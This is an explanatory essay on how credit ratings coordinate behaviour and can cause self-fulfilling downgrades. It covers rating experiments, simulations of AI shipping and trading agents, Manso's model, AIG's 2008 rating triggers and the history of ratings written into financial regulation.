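Agents can benefit from responding strongly to a public signal. Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006) defend credit ratings on this ground in *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms*. In their model, a firm has good reason to choose a safe project if investors lend at a low rate, and a risky one if they lend at a high rate. Investors set the rate according to which project they expect, so either expectation can prove correct. If enough investors follow a rating, it can lead all investors to expect the safe project, which the firm then chooses.

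*Credit Ratings and Investments* (Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, 2025) reports an experiment with 445 students in Barcelona that tested how ratings coordinate people. In each of 15 rounds, each member of a group of five decided separately whether to invest 100 points in a firm. A computer played the firm, whose action depended on its own funds plus the group's investment.

| Firm's total funds | What the firm does | What an investor gets back |
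|---|---|---|
| 300 or more | Low-risk project | 200 points with a 90% chance, otherwise nothing |
| 0 to 299 | High-risk project | 200 points with a 20% chance, otherwise nothing |
| Below 0 | Defaults | Nothing |

The firm's own funds could be anywhere from −400 to 200, and each student saw a private estimate within 30 points of the true figure. About half the students also saw a public rating, which was A if the firm's own funds were at least −31 and B if they were lower. An A could be inflated, because a firm rated A could still end up with the high-risk project if too few people invested.

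Firms rated A attracted an average of 4.29 out of five investors, compared with 3.96 for similar unrated firms. Firms rated B attracted 0.38, compared with 0.78 for their unrated counterparts. The share of firms with high-risk projects fell from 21% to 14%, while low-risk projects and defaults both became slightly more common. The students who saw ratings also had fewer unpleasant surprises.

The ratings affected the students' decisions mainly by changing what they expected other investors to do. Before each decision, the students estimated the firm's funds and how many others would invest. The number of investors they expected predicted their decisions more than twice as strongly as their estimate of the funds did. A bad rating sharply lowered that number without clearly changing their estimate of the funds. It also shifted expectations about others more than a good rating did, which suggests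 that a falsely bad rating might coordinate agents more strongly than a falsely good one.

A B rating could also be partly self-fulfilling. Any firm with own funds of −200 or more could have afforded the low-risk project if all five students had invested, but no B-rated firm raised enough money for it.

Bayona and colleagues conclude that the ratings did more good than harm. But the computer always applied the −31 line correctly, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the rater makes a mistake. The students' expectations about each other helped them coordinate on an informative rating, and would presumably also help them coordinate on a wrong one.

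### Do AI agents herd?

Language models may be less inclined than people to follow a crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), whose work Nagaraj and Lee discuss, repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models as the traders. The models relied mostly on their private information and herded less than people do. However, models explicitly told to maximise profit, as many commercial agents will be, did follow others when that was the best choice.

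Agents that don't copy each other can still move together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies language models that trade in a simulated market where the true value of the asset is known. Leading models often failed to correct wrong prices, and they tended to fail together. This tendency was stronger among more capable models. The models could stabilise the market, but not when they all used the same information. When that information was misleading, the market could become less stable than one with only *noise traders*, who buy and sell without any information.

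### A simulated freight market

In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) followed a similar consensus over time. In their simulation, fifty AI agents each had to ship one load a day for thirty days, using twenty trucking companies. Each agent saw every company's price, capacity, route specialty and rating, and ranked three companies. If its first choice was full, the load went to its second, and if that was also full, to its third. Prices rose at companies that turned loads away, and companies received reviews only for loads they carried.

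On the first day, the most popular carrier already received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. For a given set of carriers, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite. The agents had similar preferences and applied them to the same list. They can't have copied one another, because they had not yet seen each other's choices.

The consensus then weakened. The three most popular carriers had 79% of first choices on the first day, but their share settled at about 42%, compared with 18% for random choice. In one run, the favourite carrier reached its price ceiling within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Carriers with few or no reviews picked up some of the displaced loads. One excellent carrier began with a rating of 0.25 from four early reviews, carried 81 loads and finished at 0.84, close to its true reliability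 of 0.90. But this correction was expensive for shippers, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and their surplus halved.

Capacity limits accounted for most of the favourite carrier's loss of share. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite took longer to lose share but ended at about the same level. The outcome was much worse when every shipper used the same fixed scoring formula instead of a language model. With all twenty carriers on the list, shippers using the formula found trucks for only 23% of loads, compared with about 90% for those using language models.

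Ezaki and colleagues also changed what the agents could see. The table shows the share of the three most popular carriers at the end of the month, measured by an index that gives more weight to recent choices.

| What Ezaki and colleagues changed | Final share of the top three carriers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (live customer ratings) | 46% |
| True reliability in place of ratings | 46% |
| Ratings frozen at their starting values | 43% |
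| A popularity score for each carrier | About 44% |
| A mix of models from three companies | 41% |
| Each carrier's remaining capacity that day | 29% |

Only the last change had a clearly detectable effect. The result for true reliability doesn't show whether accurate ratings are useful, because a carrier's reliability in this simulation affected only its reviews. Even an unreliable carrier delivered every load it accepted, so a shipper lost nothing by choosing one.

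The popularity score is the closest thing here to a test of copying, and it didn't make the agents herd more. However, the freight comparison included only five runs with the score, so it could have missed a modest effect. Ezaki and colleagues note that people reacted differently in the MusicLab experiment, where social signals made success more unequal and less predictable.

A carrier's remaining capacity also shows what other agents have chosen, since it falls as they book. But seeing it led the agents to make different choices from one another, because a nearly full truck is a poor choice however good the carrier is. It also roughly doubled the shippers' surplus, from 0.19 to 0.41. A software provider with room for every agent would never fill up, so a first-day consensus on it could last much longer.

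## Downgrades that cause the failure they predict

In the freight simulation, an excellent carrier with a poor early rating picked up enough displaced loads to restore its reputation. But a real provider has to pay its bills while it waits for its rating to recover. If a downgrade drives away its customers or raises its costs, the provider becomes more likely to fail, so the lower rating becomes accurate.

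This loop is familiar from lending. A company with a lower credit rating pays more to borrow, and the extra interest makes default more likely, which justifies an even lower rating. The loop can be much faster when a contract contains a *rating trigger*, a clause that requires payment, collateral or termination if a rating falls to a stated level.

### Two accurate ratings for the same firm

*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models the loop with one firm and one rater. (The journal version, Manso (2013), reaches the same conclusions.) The firm earns a cash flow δ that varies at random. The after-tax interest on its debt, c(R), rises as its rating R falls.

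The owner decides when to default. In a bad month the owner can cover the interest out of pocket and hope that business recovers, but at some point that hope is no longer worth the money. The owner's stake is worth

W = E ∫ e^(−rt) [δ_t − c(R_t)] dt,

which is the expected income after interest from now until default, with later income discounted at the rate r. The owner's best policy is to default the first time the cash flow falls to a certain level, δ_B. Higher interest raises δ_B, so the owner gives up sooner.

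The rater wants only to be accurate. Each grade stands for a range of probabilities that the firm will default within a fixed period, and the rater sets the cash-flow levels, H, at which the firm moves from one grade to the next. If the owner will give up sooner, default is more likely at any given cash flow, so the rater has to raise H.

In equilibrium, δ_B is the owner's best choice given H, and H is accurate given δ_B. Because each rises with the other, more than one pair can satisfy both conditions. To find the most lenient equilibrium, Manso starts with a rater that gives the top grade whatever the cash flow, works out when the owner would default, corrects the ratings to match, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Starting with the lowest grade instead leads to the harshest equilibrium. If both starting points lead to the same equilibrium, it is the only one.

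A simplified example with invented numbers shows how two different ratings of the same firm can both be accurate. Suppose grade A means a chance of default below 5% in the next year, B means 5% to 10%, C means 10% to 20%, and D means 20% or more. The grade sets the firm's interest rate, which affects its chance of default.

| Grade the rater gives | Chance of default | Grade this justifies | Chance of default after a small shock | Grade this justifies |
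|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | A | 6% | B |
| B | 9% | B | 11% | C |
| C | 18% | C | 21% | D |
| D | 28% | D | 31% | D |

Before the shock, any grade becomes accurate once the rater gives it. A rater that chose D would have a good prediction record, but could not tell from it that an A would have been just as accurate and would have saved many firms.

The shock adds only two or three percentage points to the chance of default at each grade, but that is enough to make the A rating inaccurate. The rater downgrades the firm to B, the higher interest makes B too generous, and the rater downgrades it again to D, by which point its chance of default has risen from 4% to 31%. Manso shows that small shocks can cause falls of several grades, or immediate default, when they eliminate the lenient equilibrium. This cliff comes from the feedback between the rating and the firm, unlike the cliffs at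 a shared cut-off.

In Manso's main numerical example, bankruptcy destroys 20% of the firm's value. The present value of expected bankruptcy losses is about 10% of the firm's assets in the harsh equilibrium and close to zero in the lenient one.

However, the feedback in that example is very strong. The firm's cash flow averages 1 in the long run, and it pays interest of 0.75 with the high rating and 1.3 with the low one, so a low-rated firm owes more in interest than it earns on average. Downgrades usually cost borrowers much less. In the 1,988 loans that Herpfer and Maturana study in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, a one-grade downgrade adds an average of 0.137 percentage points to the interest rate.

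Manso finds several equilibria when the firm's income tends to return to a normal level, as much of the evidence on company earnings suggests it does. There is only one equilibrium if shocks to income are permanent, as in the standard model, geometric Brownian motion. There is also only one if the firm's interest doesn't depend on its rating, because the rating then has no effect on the firm.

### Adding a second rater

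A second rater can make matters worse. In Manso's extension, two raters compete to be more accurate, and the outcome depends on which rating the debt contract uses when they disagree. The last column of the table shows how many contracts of each kind were in a sample of 50 that Manso cites from Wiemann's work.

| Rating the contract uses | Equilibrium that survives | Contracts in the sample |
|---|---|---|
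| Lowest | The harshest | 20 |
| Highest | The most lenient | 22 |
| Average | The harshest, if one harsh rater can bankrupt the firm at once | 8 |

Suppose the contract uses the lowest rating and both raters are lenient. If one switches to harsh standards, its rating sets the interest, and the owner defaults sooner. The harsh rater's predictions are now accurate and its rival's are not, so the rival must become harsh too. If the contract uses the highest rating and both raters are harsh, a switch to lenient standards by one delays default, and the other must become lenient too. With an average, both raters end up harsh if a single harsh rater is enough to make the firm default immediately, however lenient the other is.

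An AI agent that requires a provider to pass every scanner is in effect using the lowest rating. If the scanners' verdicts affect whether providers survive, adding scanners could therefore increase failures. An agent that accepts a pass from any scanner is using the highest rating. This looks better in Manso's model, but the model assumes that raters are honest and can't be manipulated. In practice, a dishonest provider would only have to get past the weakest scanner.

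### AIG in September 2008

American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets, is the best-known case of rating triggers draining a company's cash. Its Financial Products unit sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on bonds. The swaps that caused the trouble covered securities backed largely by mortgages.

Most of these contracts required AIG to hand over collateral once the insured securities had lost a certain share of their value. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) explains that the permitted loss often depended on AIG's own credit rating. In December 2007, for example, Goldman Sachs allowed a 4% loss and Société Générale an 8% loss, as long as AIG kept a rating in the AA range. After a downgrade, AIG would owe more collateral even if the securities had lost no more value.

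AIG estimated the size of these demands in its August filing, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008). If Moody's downgraded the company to A1 and Standard & Poor's to A+, clients could call for up to $13.3 billion more collateral, and either side could end contracts early at a cost to AIG of up to $4.6 billion. A downgrade one grade lower could add $1.2 billion in collateral and $0.8 billion in termination costs, bringing the total to $19.9 billion.

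On Friday 12 September, Standard & Poor's warned that it might cut AIG's rating by up to three grades. AIG tried to raise capital over the weekend, but its share price had almost halved in four days. Late on Monday afternoon, Standard & Poor's lowered its rating of AIG by three grades, and Moody's and Fitch each lowered theirs by two. McDonald and Paulson report how much collateral clients had called for on the mortgage-related swaps and how much of it AIG had posted.

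| Date in 2008 | Called | Posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

McDonald and Paulson attribute the $8.6 billion rise in collateral calls between the Friday and the Monday to the triggers. Falling valuations probably contributed too, since the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy that Monday. Société Générale's calls rose by $5.5 billion, but ending its 8% allowance could have added at most about $1.5 billion, since its swaps had covered $18.6 billion of securities in December 2007.

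After the downgrades, AIG estimated that it would need more than $20 billion for collateral and early terminations. According to AIG's *Form 10-K* for 2008, its Financial Products unit ended up needing about $32 billion within about 15 days, partly because market values also changed. The $32.0 billion in the table is a different figure, the running total of collateral calls on one group of swaps, much of which AIG had already paid.

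Two figures for the collateral that AIG posted after its rescue also differ, but they are compatible. McDonald and Paulson get $17.7 billion by subtracting the $22.4 billion posted before the rescue from a total of $40.1 billion for 2007 and 2008. They also quote $16.5 billion from the Congressional Oversight Panel, which reviewed the government's rescue programme. The Panel's figure covers only swaps on securities later bought by a vehicle that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York set up.

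According to the House Oversight Committee (2012), rising collateral calls led to AIG's downgrades, which triggered more calls. The effect also spread to parties whose contracts had no downgrade trigger. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Crisis* (2011) reports that a growing number of firms refused to deal with AIG because they feared it would fail. On 16 September the Federal Reserve (2008) announced a loan to AIG of up to $85 billion, and the government would receive a 79.9% stake in the company in return.

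### How far the triggers were to blame

AIG was facing a second run. Its life insurance companies lent out bonds in return for cash, and AIG had put about 65% of that cash into investments sensitive to house prices and mortgage defaults. The borrowers could return the bonds and demand their cash, usually within a month. On 15 September they took back $5.2 billion. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, as quoted by McDonald and Paulson, they demanded $24 billion between 12 and 30 September.

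Peirce (2014), in *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*, argues that securities lending contributed as much to AIG's collapse as the swaps did, but that the usual account neglects it. The losses support this argument. AIG lost at least $21 billion on securities lending and more than $30 billion on the swaps. Without the rescue, eight of its eleven largest US life insurers in the lending programme would have ended 2008 with negative capital.

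Ratings probably also contributed to this second run. McDonald and Paulson think the prospect of further losses and downgrades made the borrowers leave faster. The borrowers were acting on expectations, whereas the swap clients were using rights in their contracts.

AIG was already weak before the downgrades, and was $4.5 billion behind on its collateral. Of the insured securities that the New York Fed's vehicle bought and that McDonald and Paulson could trace, 59% had suffered write-downs by October 2014. The vehicle still earned 35% on its purchases, because it bought near the bottom of the market and was able to wait. McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG was short of both cash and capital. The triggers made its crisis faster and larger, but AIG might have failed without them.

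### Why raters hesitate

A rater that understands that a downgrade can cause the failure it predicts has a reason to delay it. Herpfer and Maturana looked for such delays in loans from 2000 to 2016 whose interest rates depended only on credit ratings. Each loan has a schedule showing how much a downgrade would cost the borrower. Some steps down cost nothing and others are expensive, so they could compare the same borrower at different times.

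When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a 26% reduction from the average of about 2.6%. The downgrades that did occur came about 155 days later. Raters were more reluctant to downgrade when their own grade determined the interest rate and when the borrower was a more profitable client. Herpfer and Maturana found no such pattern in loans whose interest depended on accounting ratios instead of ratings.

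The rater may be reluctant to downgrade because it is trying to spare the borrower a needless default, as in Manso's lenient equilibrium, or because it is trying to please a client, since borrowers pay for their own ratings. The evidence favours the second explanation. Ratings remain accurate in the lenient equilibrium, but Herpfer and Maturana found that, among borrowers with the same grade, those for whom a downgrade would cost more were closer to default.

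The delay can also transfer the risk to people who don't know about it. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, banks raised the interest they charged by about 6% of the average margin. Banks were also more likely to sell these loans, and the investors who bought them received much less compensation for the same bias.

Prompt downgrades also cause problems. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard & Poor's said its ratings typically left out the risk from rating triggers: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". But triggers affect a firm's chance of default, so ratings that ignore them are inaccurate. Moody's instead decided to test whether firms could survive if their triggers went off. Manso objects that this can select the harsh equilibrium. In the example with four grades, the firm would fail a test that assumed a D,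 although an A was also accurate before the shock.

Manso's solution is for the firm to pay the rater a small fee for as long as the firm survives. If the rater cares mainly about accuracy, the fee only affects its choice between equally accurate policies, and it will choose the lenient one.

*An Equilibrium Theory of Credit Rating* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2014) reaches the opposite conclusion about leniency. In its model, creditors decide whether to leave their money in a firm, which survives if its spare cash covers the withdrawals. If creditors know that the rater favours the firms it rates, they give little weight to a good rating and a lot to a bad one, so the bias causes more defaults on average. The paper also shows that an unbiased rater may become too harsh when creditors are short of cash. Bad ratings then push firms into default, so a rater that wants to make correct predictions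 gains by issuing more bad ratings.

The two models differ mainly in how people respond to ratings. In Manso's model, a contract fixes the response, while creditors in the other model consider why the rater gave the grade. An AI agent that compares a score with a cut-off behaves like Manso's contract, so a lenient score would keep it doing business with a provider. But the agent would then be sending work and prepayments without knowing that the rater had delayed bad news.

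### What a downgrade could do to a provider of AI services

No AI agent or service is known to have failed through this loop, so what follows is inferred from lending. Suppose a provider earns $5 a month from each customer after the direct costs of serving them. It has $5,000 in savings and fixed costs of $3,000 a month. Its score falls from 91 to 89, and its customers use the three sets of cut-offs from the earlier example.

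| Cut-offs of the 1,000 agents | Monthly profit at 91 | Monthly profit at 89 | Time until savings run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 70 to 100 | $500 | $165 | Never |
| 600 at 90, the other 400 spread evenly from 70 to 100 | $1,400 | −$1,735 | 2.9 months |
| All at 90 | $2,000 | −$3,000 | 1.7 months |

In the last two rows, a rater predicting whether the provider will still be open in six months could be right either way, because the provider would stay open with a score of 91 and close with a score of 89. When all the cut-offs are at 90, the provider is most profitable before the downgrade and fails fastest after it.

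A clause that let customers demand their prepayments back when the score fell below 90 would work like AIG's triggers. With the prepayments assumed earlier, the provider could owe $100,000 at once. Tomašev and colleagues propose canceling access when a reputation score suddenly drops, which could have a similar effect by stopping jobs that the provider needs to finish before it can collect payment.

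Many trust scores would not complete this loop by themselves, because they average past feedback rather than predict whether a provider will survive. A provider with 100 ratings that average 89 would need ten new ratings of 100 to get back to 90. If every agent's cut-off is 90, no agent will use the provider, so none can give it an honest new rating. Its score then stays just below the cut-off, and falls further only if the provider lowers its quality to save money or abandons jobs, or if the rater penalises inactivity.

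For a downgrade to cause the failure of an AI provider, several things must therefore be true:

- Many customers use the same score and have cut-offs close together.
- The provider has large costs or debts that don't shrink when it loses work.
- It can't find other customers, borrow money or start again under a new name before its savings run out.
- The loss of income makes its service worse or forces it to close.
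- Nobody corrects the score or sends the provider trial work in time.

The second and third conditions probably fail for many small software agents. An agent that rents computing power by the minute spends less when it has fewer customers, and one without a valuable record loses little by registering again. The loop is more plausible for providers that have reserved hardware, hired people or borrowed money to expand. These providers may also be the hardest to replace, because a substitute would need the same equipment or staff to take over their customers.

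## How credit ratings were written into rules

A downgrade does the most damage when many customers have cut-offs close together, and a written rule can give them all the same cut-off. *Hard-wiring* means writing a rating cut-off into a law, contract, protocol or software default so that a rating change forces action. AIG's swap contracts did this privately, and over several decades regulators did it in rules for banks, brokers, funds and insurers. The effects of hard-wiring are best documented for credit ratings.

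Credit ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a borrower in default. Most letters have plus and minus versions, and each step on this finer scale is a *notch*. Bonds rated BBB− or above are *investment grade*, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". BBB− and BB+ are one notch apart, but many rules treat them very differently.

### From bank examiners to an official list of raters

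John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909, and for two decades investors could use or ignore his ratings. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, traces official use to 1930, when the Federal Reserve Banks began to consult ratings while examining the bonds that member banks held. An official at the New York bank devised weights that combined the ratings in a portfolio into a single number for its "desirability".

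The first formal rule to use credit ratings came in 1931, when the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them value bonds rated BBB or higher at the price they had paid. Banks had to write off part of the value of lower-rated bonds. Bond prices were falling, so the rule spared banks from recording losses on their higher-rated bonds.

In 1936 the Comptroller banned banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". The ruling defined the term using "recognized rating manuals", and a doubtful bond needed the support of at least two. More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bonds failed the test. Bankers protested that ratings described a company's past and favoured large firms. The Comptroller replied that bank directors were still responsible for their own investments and that the office did not intend to delegate this responsibility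 to the rating services. Within a few years, though, a bond rated below BBB could hardly ever be sold to a bank. Companies also started to seek ratings before issuing bonds, a service the agencies had not previously provided.

The 1936 ruling didn't specify whose manuals counted. That changed when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, rewrote its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. *Adoption of Uniform Net Capital Rule and an Alternative Net Capital Requirement* (1975), which took effect on 1 September, gave better treatment to bonds with good ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" but didn't define the phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), SEC staff decided that Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch qualified because the market already used them nationally. The SEC added only four more agencies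 by 2000, on a basis the Service sums up as "we know it when we see it".

Other regulators adopted the category of recognised rating agencies. By 1999 Partnoy had found more than 1,000 references to these agencies in securities regulation and related documents, and others in the rules for pensions, banking, housing and insurance.

### What a one-notch fall required

The net capital rule required brokers to subtract a percentage of each security's market value, called a *haircut*, when calculating their capital. The SEC (2014) explains that debt with high ratings from at least two recognised agencies had lower haircuts. Other securities had catch-all haircuts of 15% or 40%, or 100% if they had no ready market. A highly rated bond with five to ten years to maturity had a 7% haircut. If only two agencies rated the bond and one of them cut it from BBB− to BB+, the haircut rose to at least 15%.

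Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital that European banks adopted in 2007 and 2008, extended the method to lending. A bank using the agreement's standard approach multiplied each loan by a risk weight that depended on the borrower's rating, and needed capital equal to 8% of the result. For companies, the weight was 20% for ratings of AA− or higher, 50% for A+ to A−, 100% for BBB+ to BB−, and 150% for anything lower. Unrated companies had a weight of 100%, so a weak borrower was better off unrated than rated B.

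US state regulators sorted insurers' bonds into six classes that followed the agencies' grades, and each class had its own capital charge. The table applies these rules to a holding of $10 million. (The insurance figures are the basic charges for life insurers in the 2000s, before adjustments.)

| Rule and holding | One-notch fall | Capital needed before | Capital needed after |
|---|---|---|---|
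| SEC net capital rule, bond with 5–10 years left | BBB− to BB+ | $700,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Basel II, loan to a company | A− to BBB+ | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Basel II, slice of a mortgage pool | BBB− to BB+ | $800,000 | $2,800,000 |
| Life insurer, corporate bond | BBB− to BB+ | $130,000 | $460,000 |

None of these rules required holders to sell. A holder with spare capital could keep the bond, while one without it had to raise more capital or sell some assets. Holders differ in how much capital they can spare, so a capital charge works less like a single shared cut-off than it first appears.

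Other rules did set a hard limit. Money market funds, which savers treat almost like cash, make short-term loans to companies by buying *commercial paper*. From 1991 the SEC allowed them to put no more than 5% of their assets in paper with the second-highest short-term rating, and no more than 1% in such paper from any one company. A fund with $1 billion in assets could buy at most $10 million of a company's paper once its rating fell from the top to the second level. The limit applied to purchases, but commercial paper matures within months, so a company that needed to renew its loans lost the lender almost as surely as if the fund had sold its paper.

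Many pension and bond funds promise clients that they will hold only investment-grade bonds, and index funds must drop a bond when it leaves the index they follow. Private parties set these cut-offs, but a manager who ignores one breaches a contract or departs from the benchmark.

Central banks had their own cut-offs. A bank that borrows from the European Central Bank must hand over collateral. Before October 2008, that collateral needed a rating of at least A−. The central bank then lowered the minimum to BBB− for most assets because the financial crisis was making good collateral scarce. If a bond lost its last qualifying rating, the bank had to replace it or repay the loan. For government bonds, the best rating from any accepted agency counted. Portugal's bonds remained eligible for years during the euro crisis because one accepted agency, the Canadian firm DBRS, kept the country at investment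 grade when the three largest did not.

### The regulatory-licence argument

Rating agencies became more profitable after the 1970s even though, in Partnoy's view, their ratings gave investors less information. The agencies had missed a series of large failures and often cut a rating only after the bonds' market price had fallen.

Partnoy's explanation is that the agencies had begun to sell savings created by regulation. Suppose a rule makes it expensive for insurers and brokers to own bonds rated below BBB−. A company rated BBB− can borrow from them at a lower rate and save, say, $2 million a year, so it will pay for that rating even if investors learn nothing from it. Partnoy calls the right to confer this saving a *regulatory licence*. Before the rule, an agency that gave careless ratings lost its readers and then its income, but after it, the agency's income is safe as long as the regulator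 continues to recognise it. If the regulator recognises only a few agencies, they can also charge more than they could in open competition.

On this argument, the rules of the 1930s did less harm than those of the 1970s because they accepted ratings from any recognised manual. Partnoy also notes that ratings didn't become much more important between 1940 and 1973, when regulators added no major new rules of this kind.

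One reply is that investors used ratings because they were informative. Investors paid for Moody's manuals for twenty years before any regulator mentioned them. Partnoy cites a study of 1900 to 1943 in which about 10% of bonds that Moody's rated Aaa defaulted, compared with more than 40% of those it rated Ba. A regulator looking for a simple measure of risk would choose one that already worked. Both sides therefore expect ratings, official use and low borrowing costs to appear together, and only a case in which one changes without the others can show which side is right.

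### Tests of the argument

The 1991 limits on money market funds are Partnoy's own test, using figures from the Federal Reserve economists Crabbe and Post.

| Period | Funds' holdings of second-tier paper | Share of fund assets |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 1989 | $24.7 billion | 8.22% |
| First half of 1990 | $13.8 billion | 4.24% |
| December 1990 | $6.0 billion | 1.30% |
| June 1991 | $1.4 billion | 0.40% |
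| December 1991 | $23 million | 0.01% |

The extra interest that second-tier companies paid rose from 0.21 to 0.47 percentage points between June 1990 and February 1991, but the higher rate didn't bring the funds back. Fitch gained 15 to 20 clients because companies needed top ratings from two agencies.

The timing weakens the case somewhat. The funds had already cut their holdings by almost half when the SEC proposed the limits in July 1990. Several issuers had defaulted in 1989 and 1990, and a recession was beginning. The funds also went far below the 5% the rule allowed, which suggests they feared losses or bad publicity as well as the regulator.

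A cleaner test came in February 2003, when the SEC certified DBRS as a fourth agency for use in its rules. DBRS was already publishing its ratings, so the certification gave investors no new information about borrowers. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, compared what happened to bonds that DBRS had rated more or less favourably than the other certified agencies had. A DBRS rating one notch higher was associated with a 0.39 percentage point fall in the firm's cost of debt, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of borrowing.

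Kisgen and Strahan found that the effect of certification on borrowing costs came from firms that DBRS rated better than its rivals did. The licence argument predicts this pattern, because a newly certified rating benefits a bondholder when it moves the bond into a cheaper regulatory class. If certification had instead persuaded investors that DBRS was more competent than they had thought, a worse rating from DBRS should have raised a firm's borrowing costs about as much as a better one lowered them.

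Private rules can have similar effects. Lehman Brothers ran the main indexes of US bonds, and until mid-2005 it classified a bond by the lower of its Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings. It then added Fitch and switched to the middle of the three. A bond with a BBB− from Moody's and Fitch and a BB+ from Standard & Poor's moved from the junk index to the investment-grade index, although no agency had changed its rating and no law had changed. *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation* (Chen, Lookman, Schürhoff and Seppi, 2014) found that the prices of bonds reclassified in this way rose. Part of a rating's value therefore comes from conventions among investors, which can arise without the state.

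Another natural experiment supports the view that ratings affect bond prices through the information they carry. In 1982 Moody's divided its broad grades into finer ones, without warning and for all bonds at once. Kliger and Sarig found in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (2000) that bonds gained value if the finer grade was better than investors had expected and lost value if it was worse. Few rules depended on the finer grades at the time, so investors were probably reacting mostly to the new information.

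These tests suggest that investors value a rating both for the information it gives them and for what it lets them do. The DBRS result measures only the second kind of value, and only for firms that already had other ratings. It doesn't show that a company's first rating is uninformative, and Partnoy's claim that agencies hardly need a good reputation goes further than any of this evidence.

### The mass downgrades of 2007 and 2008

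Securities made from home loans were the worst test of official reliance on ratings. A bank pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments in slices called *tranches*. The senior tranche was paid first and lost money only after losses had wiped out the tranches below it, so agencies could rate it AAA even when the mortgages were risky. Banks then pooled lower tranches from many deals into *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs) and divided those into tranches too, most of them again rated AAA.

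The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating, Aaa, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006, Moody's gave that rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated Aaa that year.

Benmelech and Dlugosz report in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that Moody's downgraded about 36,000 tranches of securities in 2007 and 2008, more than 11,000 of which had been rated Aaa. In November 2007 alone, Moody's made more than 2,000 downgrades, and 500 of those tranches fell by more than ten notches. The average downgrade over the two years was around five notches, about twice the average for 2005 and 2006.

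Many ratings fell together largely because they rested on the same few assumptions. The safety of a senior tranche depends on how likely the loans are to default together, which follows the formula for joint errors given earlier. A simple example is a security that loses money only if two bonds both default.

| Chance that each bond defaults | Correlation between defaults | Chance that the security loses money |
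|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.25% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 2.8% |

A rater that uses the first row when the third is correct understates the risk elevenfold, and it repeats that mistake on every deal if it always uses the same model. *Ratings Reform* (2014) cites a detailed analysis of this weakness by Coval, Jurek and Stafford, who found ratings on such products highly inaccurate.

The Commission found that Moody's model gave little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices, and that the agency didn't adjust it as prices rose to record levels. When Moody's rated CDOs, it relied on its existing ratings of the mortgage securities inside them instead of examining the mortgages again, so mistakes in those ratings carried over into the CDO ratings. Banks also knew the agencies' models and could design deals that only just qualified for the grade they wanted.

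Benmelech and Dlugosz found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, and that their downgrades tended to be more severe. This suggests that some issuers had shopped for the most generous rating. Rules that accept a grade from any recognised agency make this worthwhile.

The downgrades partly corrected bad arithmetic, but they also reflected a real collapse in house prices and borrowers defaulting together. They didn't always predict large losses. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) found that non-government mortgage securities issued up to 2008 and first rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013, excluding CDOs, which did far worse. That is far more than an AAA security should lose, but much less than a fall to junk would imply. Under Basel II, a bank couldn't wait to see the eventual losses before adjusting its capital. For $10 million of a tranche, it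 needed $160,000 of capital at AAA and $2.8 million at BB+. Below BB−, it had to deduct the whole $10 million from its capital.

### Forced sales by insurers

If a rule pushes many holders to sell the same bond, its price may fall below what the bond is worth. But a downgrade can also lower the price by revealing bad news, so a fall alone doesn't show that the bond is underpriced.

*Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, 2011) used data on US insurers' trades from 2001 to 2005 to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of bad news about the bonds. Insurers held more than a third of investment-grade corporate bonds, so other buyers could not easily absorb everything they wanted to sell. Insurers closer to their regulatory capital limits were more likely to sell bonds that had fallen to junk. All the insurers had seen the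 same downgrade, so this difference points to the rules. The prices of bonds whose holders were under more pressure fell further and later recovered, as one would expect if forced selling had pushed them too low, whereas bad news would have lowered them permanently. The effect was larger when insurers as a group were weak and other investors were short of money.

Other researchers think the effect is smaller. In a 2012 paper, *Fallen Angels and Price Pressure*, Ambrose, Cai and Helwege used companies' share prices to identify downgrades that brought little new information. They found little sign that insurers' selling had depressed the prices of those bonds. The two results are compatible if selling pressure matters mainly for bonds held by many weak insurers. Still, it is unsafe to assume that every downgrade across a regulatory line sets off a fire sale.

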